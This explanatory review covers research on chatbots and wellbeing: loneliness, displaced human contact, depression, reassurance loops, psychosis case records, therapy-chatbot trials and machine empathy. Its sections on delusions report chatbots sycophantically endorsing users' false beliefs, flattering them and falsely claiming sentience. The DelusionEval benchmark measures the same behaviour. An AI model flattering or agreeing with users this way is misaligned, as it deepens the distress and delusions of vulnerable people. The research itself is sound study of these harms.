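The link between chatbot use and wellbeing depended on who was using the app and why, though heavier use at first seemed to go with higher wellbeing. Among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, intense use went with lower wellbeing, most strongly when companionship was their main motive. People who found their use meaningful or took pride in it tended to have high wellbeing. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with the chatbot had lower wellbeing, whereas opening up to another person usually goes with higher wellbeing.

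The researchers suggest a vicious circle, in which isolated people turn to a companion chatbot and then see even less of others. But the survey was cross-sectional, so a newly divorced person who confided in a chatbot every night could fit the pattern even if the chatbot was helping.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up about a year later, links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less contact with people. This tests the vicious circle more closely, but the researchers measured time spent with others only at the follow-up, so they could not tell whether it had fallen since the start.

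In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. It did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection, but people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Both processes could be happening at once, though the researchers called their analyses exploratory and cautioned against strong conclusions.

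### How a chatbot could displace a friend

People can come to replace human company with a chatbot without deciding to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that begins with an ordinary task. A worker asks a chatbot to help with a tense email and, while explaining the background, complains about a colleague. The reply is unexpectedly kind, so the worker starts to see the chatbot as a source of comfort. After the next argument, they may try it first, because it is available at midnight and they don't risk embarrassment or being a burden. The worker then tells friends about fewer troubles, and the friendships have fewer chances to deepen.

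The evidence for this comes from the same ChatGPT trial. At the start and end of the four weeks, participants said whether they would choose to talk to a human about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to an AI about them.

| Assigned topic | Preference for humans | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Anything they liked | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
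| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, these shifts are better evidence of cause than the link with hours of use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants answered separately about humans and AI and could choose both, so the rise for AI didn't automatically produce the fall for humans.

Shi and colleagues also argue that one good experience with a chatbot makes people more likely to choose one again. That is plausible, but the trial tested a month of daily conversations, not the effect of one conversation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated preferences may not match what they do. For example, someone may say in a survey that they would talk to ChatGPT, but still ring their sister when their father falls ill.

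The same shift could make people slower to get help. A friend who hears about a problem may ask about it again the next week or insist on a visit to the doctor. If talking to a chatbot brings enough relief for the evening, the user may put off telling anyone, and nobody else will know to ask. This would matter most for conditions that get worse without treatment. The trial didn't record when people who needed help contacted a friend or a doctor, so it can't show whether this happened.

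### Taking the chatbot away

If chatbots displace human company, people who stop using them should spend more time with other people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and enforced the break by blocking more than 30 assistants.

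Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the one-day group, which would move about 4 people in 100 from above the old average for loneliness to below it. People also had more frequent contact in person and felt better supported. Their working time, emotional state and general wellbeing didn't change detectably.

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, and relationships or personal reflection made up only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected, so they were mostly not using it for company. ChatGPT seems to have displaced human contact through small requests. Some participants wrote that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet can turn into a chat about the weekend, and people who ask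 ChatGPT instead miss that conversation.

However, only about 8% of the written answers described turning to people for something AI would have done, and 42% reported little or no change in social life. Expectations may also have affected the results, as in the trials of social media breaks, since people who expect to become more sociable may arrange to see more friends.

Two weeks after the break ended, the group that had given up AI for longer was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, although only 442 people answered that survey. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from the break, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the chatbot becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. Those who used it for more hours a day did not benefit more, which fits poorly with the idea that every extra hour with a chatbot does a little more harm.

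*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reviewed research up to January 2026 and rated the evidence on whether chatbots replace human company as thin. The French trial and this one have since strengthened it considerably. One trial added personal conversations with AI and the other took AI away, and in both, people were lonelier when they used AI more.

### People with nobody to turn to

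A chatbot can replace human company only for people who have some. A widower who can't easily leave the house may use one instead of watching television in the evening. In *Can AI make us less lonely?*, De Freitas accepts that the fear of users withdrawing from other people is reasonable, but argues that any debate about it should also consider the loneliness chatbots relieve. Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, similarly suggests that companions might be more valuable to isolated older people than to university students, who have plenty of chances to meet people.

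The evidence on isolated people is promising but weak. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study in which Valerie Jones gave Amazon Echo voice assistants to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose device had a video screen. One man used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, so some of the benefit may have come from easier contact with other people. Osmonbekov also reports that loneliness fell in a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot. Results like these can't show what would have happened without the technology, and loneliness often changes over a few months anyway.

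In the Character.AI survey, isolated people were the group in which intense use went with lower wellbeing, which is a reason to doubt that they benefit most. But it may also be that the unhappiest isolated people use companions most. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed data from 467 people who used AI socially. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for in the relationship, but the type of bond was only weakly related to their general loneliness.

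Companion chatbots might also help shy people rehearse for human contact. Someone could practise asking a colleague to lunch before doing it. The trials offer little support for this so far. Three weeks with a companion didn't improve social health overall, and the French participants saw less of their friends. But none of these researchers were trying to teach social skills, and an ordinary companion is rather poor practice because it makes few demands. A chatbot that had its users try each conversation with a real person might do better.

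Isolated people can also turn to options that involve other humans. De Freitas and colleagues cite a programme in which trained callers phoned people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell over the four weeks. Such calls require enough trained callers, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, so a chatbot could be worth offering to people on a waiting list even if the calls work better.

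## Do chatbots worsen anxiety, depression or delusions?

Adults who use AI every day are slightly more likely to be depressed than those who don't, but distress often seems to come before heavy use. Psychiatrists have described patients whose delusions grew worse during long conversations with a chatbot. Nobody knows how common this is, or how many of these patients would have become just as ill without the chatbot. But in a few short trials, people who talked through their problems with a chatbot ended up less depressed than people who got no help.

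### Depression among daily users

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025 about their AI use and symptoms of depression. About one in ten used AI daily. After adjusting for age, income and other background differences, the study found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (a score of 10 or more on the PHQ-9).

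Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so the figure doesn't mean that 29% more people were depressed. Among less frequent users, 25.9% scored 10 or more, which gives odds of 0.35. Multiplying those odds by 1.29 gives 0.45, or about 31%. Daily use was therefore associated with about 5 more people in every 100 scoring 10 or more.

On the 27-point scale, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If each extra session caused harm, the heaviest users should have scored worst.

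Personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. Social media use didn't explain the association. "Personal" use included everything from finding recipes to confiding in the AI, so the survey can't show whether emotional conversations account for the link. Its questions were also about "artificial intelligence" in general, not just chatbots.

The link between AI use and depression was clearest at ages 45 to 64, where daily users had 1.54 times the odds of depression, although the paper's summary describes it as strongest among younger users. Perlis and colleagues found no clear link among 18- to 24-year-olds. Their survey was cross-sectional, and they say the results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI more, or with neither causing the other.

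Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, collected 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire that leaves out the PHQ-9's question about self-harm. The 195 people who scored 10 or more discussed mental health in 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for everyone else. They also held more of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%).

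Depressed people in this sample therefore used ChatGPT mostly for other things, like everyone else. Their late-night use could reflect worry, insomnia or a night shift. After adjusting for topic and other differences, Sehgal and colleagues found no reliable sign that ChatGPT was more sycophantic towards depressed users. A language model labelled the conversations, and the researchers treat its labels as exploratory.

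### Does the distress come first?

The best-known study of timing, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 3,843 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, in spring 2022 and again that autumn. Each time, the pupils answered questions about depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, such as whether they felt upset when they couldn't use it. The share the researchers counted as dependent rose from 17% to 24%.

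The researchers used two equations together, so that each problem could predict the other:

later dependence = *a* × earlier dependence + *b* × earlier depression

later depression = *c* × earlier depression + *d* × earlier dependence

People who score high once tend to score high again, and the terms *a* and *c* account for this. The terms *b* and *d* show whether one problem predicts a later change in the other. Measured in standard deviations, *b* was 0.104 and *d* was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. For anxiety, the corresponding figures were 0.078 and 0.018. Distress therefore predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Using AI to escape from problems or to avoid being alone explained a small part of the link.

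This finding offers only limited reassurance about today's chatbots. Huang and colleagues counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI, and ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022. Surveys half a year apart would also miss a low mood that lasted a week. With only two surveys, the method can't fully separate changes within a pupil from lasting differences between pupils.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that students who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about social situations at the next survey, by about 0.16 standard deviations for each standard deviation of support. But feeling supported predicted slightly less loneliness. Socially anxious students may also be more likely to seek support from chatbots.

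*Living with AI Companions*, a year-long study of Character.AI users, found that people who used it more at the start tended to keep using it more, and that this later use was linked to lower wellbeing. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use. They measured later use and final wellbeing at the same time, so the link may exist because unhappy people were less likely to cut down.

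Mood can also change over shorter periods. *Beyond Her* (2026) describes people who talked to role-play companions for 14 days. Mood rose during sessions but later became unstable or declined among some vulnerable users. People who began with mild distress got worse after they stopped using the companions. Users who were mainly anxious showed no clear change in depression.

None of these studies can rule out that unhappy people choose to use chatbots more. The French trial of 12,365 people could, and its chatbot group ended the month with a more depressed mood than the control group. This is the best evidence that open-ended personal use can lower mood. It is consistent with the Chinese study, because distress can lead people to use chatbots, which can then make them feel slightly worse.

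### Asking for reassurance again and again

Clinical psychologists have a well-established account of how reassurance can keep anxiety going, developed for conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder and health anxiety. Suppose a woman notices a mole on her arm and fears it is cancer.

1. She describes the mole to a chatbot, which replies that most moles are harmless.
2. Her fear drops within seconds. Because asking brought relief, she is more likely to ask the next time she is afraid.
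3. The answer can't remove all doubt. She wonders whether she described the colour properly, and the fear returns.
4. She asks again, and never finds out that the fear would have faded if she had waited.

Therapists break this loop by helping people resist the urge to seek reassurance, so that they learn to tolerate uncertainty. The original theory is about reassurance from people such as relatives and doctors, but a chatbot might make the loop harder to break. A husband will eventually point out that his wife has asked the same question six times today. A chatbot is available all night, and if she rewords the question, it may give a slightly different answer, which gives her something new to worry about.

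There is little evidence that this happens with chatbots. Some of the Reddit posts about chatbot addiction that Canadian researchers collected described people who couldn't stop asking questions, but the posts were not clinical assessments. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* suggests that students who feel insecure without AI may repeatedly seek reassurance from it to avoid uncertainty, and notes that researchers have rarely tested such a sequence. A direct test would record people's anxiety before and after each answer, and how soon they asked again.

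Asking a chatbot about a mole once and then booking an appointment is a sensible use of it. If someone asks a sixth version of the same question, the chatbot could suggest waiting an hour before asking again.

### Dwelling on problems together

Rumination means going over distress and its causes repeatedly without moving towards a solution. Friends can do this together, which the psychologist Amanda Rose calls co-rumination. In her studies of young people, co-rumination was associated with closer friendships but also, among girls, with growing depression and anxiety.

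A chatbot might worsen a man's anxiety after he gets a curt email from his manager and decides that he is about to lose his job. When he tells the chatbot, it agrees and suggests that the manager may be building a case against him, which gives him another reason to worry. His mood sinks, and a low mood makes other bad memories easier to recall, so he returns with two more incidents. The chatbot fits these into the same story. A friend who knew the manager might have told him that all her emails are curt.

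Researchers have tested parts of this account. In the sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people became surer they were in the right after one conversation with a chatbot that took their side. But the experiments were about disputes, and feeling wronged is different from feeling hopeless. In the ChatGPT histories, sustained self-blame or hopelessness appeared in 2.0% of depressed people's conversations and 0.7% of other people's. These percentages measure what users wrote, not whether the replies made them feel worse.

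Rumination could also come first and lead people to use a chatbot. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of adults that linked social anxiety to loneliness, then rumination, then problematic chatbot use. The French trial's result is consistent with shared rumination, which its researchers suggested as a possible explanation but did not test. Researchers could compare a chatbot that elaborates on people's fears with one that asks about other explanations or a next step.

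### How agreement could strengthen a delusion

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard proposed that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, he hypothesised that the conversation seems realistic but few users understand how the software works, which leaves room for paranoia. Later researchers put more weight on sycophancy, which chatbots can learn when companies train them on people's approval. They describe an "amplification spiral", in which the chatbot adopts the user's language, personalises its replies and agrees with the user, and so helps to develop the delusional belief.

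A simple calculation shows how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. A person who hears new evidence should update the odds of a belief like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He asks a chatbot, and assumes it is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After five agreements, the odds are 32 to 9, and he is 78% sure.

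He mistakenly treats the replies as independent evidence. The chatbot's replies are based only on what he has told it, and a highly sycophantic chatbot would agree about as often if he were wrong. The true ratio is therefore close to 1, and his estimate should still be 10%. He may also start to notice more suspicious behaviour and stop confiding in friends who doubt him.

This example fits a growing suspicion better than an established delusion, which psychiatrists define partly as a belief the person won't give up when the evidence contradicts it. Once a delusion is established, a chatbot that disagreed might have little effect, and the person might come to see it as part of the conspiracy.

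Nagata and colleagues describe four roles that researchers have proposed for chatbots: a catalyst for symptoms in someone who had none, an amplifier of early symptoms, a co-author of a harmful story, and the object of the delusion itself. Only a catalyst would bring on a new illness. If a delusion features a chatbot, that is weak evidence that the chatbot caused anything, because people with psychosis have long built delusions around new technology. A 1919 paper describes a patient who believed a machine was influencing her through invisible wires.

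### Patients and medical records

Journalists and some doctors use the term "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen while someone is using a chatbot. The term is not a diagnosis, and using it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the symptoms. Many reports describe delusions without other common features of psychosis, such as hallucinations or disorganised speech.

Some individual cases clearly concern why delusions persist rather than how they began. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who believed that online media was sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed medication, but after six weeks he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The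 conversations may have kept his delusions going, but he may equally have withdrawn to the chatbot because he was still ill.

Other cases involve several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the patient's doctors concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause. In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco reported a more plausible case of a chatbot triggering psychosis, in which a woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. But she had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

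Lost sleep might link chatbots to psychosis even without sycophancy. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and notes that disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. Lost sleep can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, so talking to a chatbot until dawn could be dangerous for them.

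In the largest study of patients so far, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. Worsened delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases.

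Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 patients used a chatbot, so the 38 cases of possible harm don't give a rate of harm among users. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg", since doctors write down only what they hear about. That is plausible, but the records will also have missed helpful uses. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that some patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and that the study does not prove chatbots caused the harm.

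Many people would develop psychosis while using chatbots even if chatbots had no effect on them. Around 25 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, according to international studies. At that rate, a service with 800 million users would have about 200,000 new cases a year, and some of those people would talk to the chatbot about their delusions. OpenAI's weekly estimate of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania can't show whether a chatbot made any of them ill.

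People at risk may also seek out chatbots. In a survey of 1,003 young adults that Nagata and colleagues describe, those at elevated risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using generative AI intensively. To estimate how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would need to follow at-risk people from before they fell ill and compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who weren't.

Clinical evidence that chatbots worsen existing symptoms is stronger than evidence that they cause new ones. When a patient's delusion absorbs ideas from a chatbot and becomes firmer over the same weeks, it is reasonable to suspect the chatbot, though delusions also grow without outside influence. Østergaard argues that this evidence is enough to urge caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The advice seems sound even without proof of cause, since most patients lose little by cutting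 back on long conversations. In a 2025 editorial, published before the records study, he called for doctors to publish case reports, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

### What people and chatbots wrote

Chat logs record who introduced an idea and how the chatbot answered, which medical notes usually don't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. About half involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

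The researchers used a language model to label every message. It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It also labelled 37.5% of the chatbot's messages as attributing great significance to the user or their ideas, and 21.2% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. In one reply, the chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". On a sample that people also labelled, the model's labels matched the majority's 78% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

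These logs show that chatbots have repeatedly endorsed users' false beliefs and elaborated on them, rather than only failing to correct them. They can't show how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs without signs of delusions. They also don't include a comparison group of people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. The logs rarely show whether someone was already ill, or had stopped taking medication, before the first message.

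Many of the same researchers then tested whether other models would respond in the same way. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 users. They gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored its reply. Delusion-linked replies included any that endorsed a delusion or claimed sentience or abilities the chatbot doesn't have.

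| Model | Replies with delusion-linked content |
|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning version) | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The original figure is high partly because the researchers deliberately chose harmful passages. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better when retested. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6%, which is still large, is therefore a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress. That progress was not steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Companies have since released newer models.

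Most of the tests used passages of no more than 20 messages, while real delusional spirals can run to thousands. In a separate test, every 100 additional earlier messages raised the rate of delusion-linked replies by about 4 percentage points. Short tests may therefore understate the risk to the people who talk to chatbots most. Users also never saw the new replies, so the tests could not show whether a more sceptical chatbot would have changed anyone's mind.

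### Trials of therapy chatbots

Some chatbots seem to relieve depression when researchers design or select them for that purpose. Moore and colleagues cite this kind of evidence for possible benefits, alongside the harms in their logs. The best-known trial tested Therabot, which Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College built to deliver psychotherapy. In 2025 they reported results for 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

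After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot's users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more among Therabot's users. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice.

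The waiting-list comparison shows that people did better with Therabot than with nothing, but not whether its special design mattered. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested whether such a design matters by assigning 44 adults to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, 60 to ChatGPT and 43 to no treatment. ChatMind asks about a problem and guides the person towards a small step that might improve it, while the ChatGPT group talked about whatever was bothering them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks.

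The table shows how much more each chatbot group changed than the untreated group. The last column gives the smallest change clinicians usually consider meaningful, where the researchers cite one.

| Outcome | ChatMind | ChatGPT | Meaningful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression symptoms (PHQ-9, out of 27) | −2.67 | −2.47 | about 3.3 |
| Anxiety symptoms (GAD-7, out of 21) | −1.98 | −1.41 | about 3.7 |
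| Severity of depression and its effect on daily life (out of 20) | −1.13 | −0.54 | not given |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5, out of 25) | +0.64 | +1.02 | not given |

Only the two improvements in PHQ-9 scores were statistically significant, and both fell short of a meaningful change. Both also need some caution, because the researchers had not planned the comparison between ChatGPT and no treatment, and ChatMind's result only just remained significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes. ChatMind and ChatGPT did not differ significantly on any outcome, but the trial was too small to show that they work equally well.

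Only 39% of the ChatMind group and about 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine sessions. About 37% of all participants missed the final survey, although one of the paper's tables lists 52% as dropouts. Participants who liked AI at the start were more likely to stay, and everyone knew which group they were in, so hopeful expectations may have inflated the measured benefit.

ChatMind automatically detected language about self-harm or suicide and directed users to national helplines, while the ChatGPT group relied on OpenAI's own safeguards. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents. But as a rule of thumb, when no events occur among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 104 chatbot users that is about 3%, far above any expected rate of psychosis triggered by chatbots.

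Studies without a comparison group report larger improvements. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 Americans with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot made for mental health. By ten weeks, depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. But people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without treatment. Even so, 57% of the participants did not respond to the treatment. One of the researchers works for Slingshot AI, which develops such chatbots.

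Reviews also have difficulty separating the effects of conversational agents from recovery over time. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* covers nine studies that measured depression in older people before and after they used a conversational agent. Depression fell in all nine, by 0.18 to 0.69 standard deviations, but these figures include no comparison with people who didn't use an agent.

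### Why a good trial doesn't make ordinary use safe

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* finds relatively strong evidence that structured therapy chatbots provide short-term relief, but only for that kind of product. This result may not extend to a companion chatbot that plays a devoted partner, which has a different purpose and may encourage the social withdrawal that a therapist would try to reduce.

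The Therabot trial also differed in having staff who could correct a bad reply and contact someone who seemed to be in danger. If the trial had gone badly for one person, somebody would probably have noticed. The trial's safety record therefore reflects both the chatbot and its staff, whereas someone confiding in a general-purpose chatbot normally has no clinician following the conversation.

ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, but people in that trial had a fixed number of conversations over three weeks, with email reminders, so the result may not show how safe ordinary chatbots are at home. There, people could talk for five hours a night, return to one worry all week or build up the long histories that raised the rate of delusion-linked replies. The French trial was closer to everyday use because participants chose their own AI tool, and their mood got worse.

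Both trials' results may be correct. Nine conversations aimed at a problem could help people who want to work on it, while a daily conversation with no particular aim could encourage others to dwell on their troubles. The French result deserves more weight for the effect on people in general because that trial was more than 80 times as large.

The trials that found benefits and the reports of delusions also concern largely different people. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, which would rule out most of the patients in the Danish records. Østergaard told Aarhus University that he was "not impressed" by the therapy trials so far, and wants researchers to test chatbots as rigorously as other treatments. Such a trial in people with a history of psychosis would need close clinical supervision and a plan to stop quickly if anyone's delusions worsened.

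## Why does a chatbot seem to understand, and is that empathy?

People tend to feel understood when a reply fits both what they said and how they feel about it. A chatbot can write such a reply whether or not it feels anything. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether to call this empathy, partly because the word covers several abilities.

### Three parts of empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into recognising what another person feels, sharing the feeling, and caring enough to want to help. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) calls these cognitive, emotional and motivational empathy. Suppose a woman's father has died after a long wait for treatment. A good friend might notice that she is more angry than sad, feel some of that anger too, and come round to help arrange the funeral.

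| Part of empathy | How a written reply might display it | What the words can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the feeling | "You sound angry with the hospital" | That the guess was right, if the woman confirms it |
| Sharing the feeling | "My heart aches for you" | Nothing, since anyone can write this without aching |
| Caring enough to act | "I'm here for you" | Very little until somebody does something |

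A sympathy card from a stranger has the same limits. We believe the stranger mostly because we know people can feel sorry for one another, and a stranger can also come and help. Neither reason applies easily to a chatbot, which can suggest a helpline but can't sit with the woman at the funeral.

### ELIZA

People were confiding in computer programs long before language models existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built the first chatbot between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looked for keywords. Each keyword triggered a rule that split the user's sentence into pieces, and a second rule put some of the pieces into a stock reply.

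In *Talking Cure*, Weizenbaum gives a conversation that shows how the rules work. When the user typed "You are afraid of me", the program matched "you are", kept the rest of the sentence and changed "me" to "you". It then added a stock opening to produce "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you".

Later the user typed only "Bullies", which contained no keyword, so the program used a phrase it had saved earlier and asked whether this had anything to do with "the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program had no information about what bullies or boyfriends are. The user supplied the connection that makes the question look like a therapist's insight.

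The role Weizenbaum chose for ELIZA also helped it seem to understand. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who asks questions that encourage the client to keep talking, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*. People don't take a therapist's questions, such as what comes to mind when they think of their father, as a sign that the therapist lacks basic knowledge.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts how people wanted privacy while they confided in ELIZA. Computer scientists now call this tendency to read understanding into a program's output the "ELIZA effect." People do the same with modern chatbots, so a user's feeling of being understood is weak evidence of what the software can do.

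### How a language model writes a sympathetic reply

A language model has no list of stock replies. It writes a word or part of a word at a time, each time estimating how likely every possible next word is, given the conversation so far. The chance that it writes a particular reply is therefore:

chance of the reply = chance of word 1 given the message × chance of word 2 given the message and word 1 × …

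The user's words affect how likely each word of the chatbot's reply is. Suppose a man writes, "My dog died this morning while I was at work." People often answer such news with condolences in the writing the model learned from, so "I'm so sorry" is a likely opening. The words "while I was at work" make a sentence about guilt more likely, because people whose pets die while they are out often write about guilt, and those comforting them often respond to it. The man never mentioned guilt, so he may feel that the chatbot has understood more than he said.

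This goes well beyond ELIZA. If he does feel guilty, the model has correctly identified an unstated feeling, which is the first part of empathy, at least in a practical sense. But it has inferred what people who write such messages usually feel. A man who had nursed a dying dog for months might mainly be relieved, and a typed message doesn't include the tone of voice that could reveal this.

Companies then train their models further to give replies that people prefer. The resulting replies are very similar to one another. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support, 303 written by three language models and 290 by people with a background in psychology. The researchers marked every phrase that used one of ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, giving advice or asking a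 question.

They found that most of the models' replies followed a template. A typical reply restates what the person said and calls the feeling understandable, sometimes after an opening such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". It then gives advice and information, mixed with further reassurance. The full template fitted 83–90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones.

Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it on newer models' replies to 1,000 more posts. It fitted 60–83% of the models' replies, but only 6% of popular comments by Reddit users. About two thirds of the Reddit comments included something from the writer's own life, which the models in the first study never did.

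Raters still found the models' replies more empathic, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations in the first study. Two of the three models wrote shorter replies than the humans did, so length doesn't explain the difference. A template may also work less well when repeated daily for a month, which could be one reason participants in the four-week British trial felt less and less understood.

In the first study, only 1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model, contained a question meant to clarify the person's situation. A reply without such a question can still be comforting, but it gives the man with the dog less chance to correct a wrong guess.

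### Ratings when people don't know who wrote the reply

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with people who should be good at replying compassionately. In four experiments, 556 people read short descriptions of good or bad experiences, each followed by one human reply and one AI reply, and rated both replies for compassion on a five-point scale.

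For the first two experiments, ten online workers wrote replies, and the researchers kept those of the five most compassionate writers. For the other two, five trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the human replies. The last two columns show how much higher the AI replies scored.

| Experiment | Human writers | Raters | Authors hidden | Authors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selected online workers | 54 | +0.58 | not tested |
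| 2 | Selected online workers | 197 | +0.65 | +0.27 |
| 3 | Crisis-line volunteers | 247 | +0.83 | +0.38 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | +0.50 |

The gap in the first experiment was 0.73 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. But the task left out much of what crisis volunteers do. They normally work by telephone, where they can ask a question, hear a hesitation and ask again, but here they each wrote a single reply to an imaginary person. In these experiments, GPT-4 wrote more compassionate-sounding messages than the volunteers, which is a much narrower skill than handling a call.

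Comparisons with health professionals give similar results. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the professionals, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Thirteen studies had data suitable for pooling, and together they showed an advantage for chatbots of 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale.

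All the raters in these studies were onlookers, not the patients who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the 15 studies also used unvalidated measures, often a single question. The comparisons all used written text, and the pooled studies tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In *AI is beating doctors at empathy – because we've turned doctors into robots* (2025), Jeremy Howick, one of the reviewers, blames part of the result on doctors' working conditions. A doctor clearing a backlog of messages between appointments may write curtly to a patient they care about.

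### What changes when people see a label

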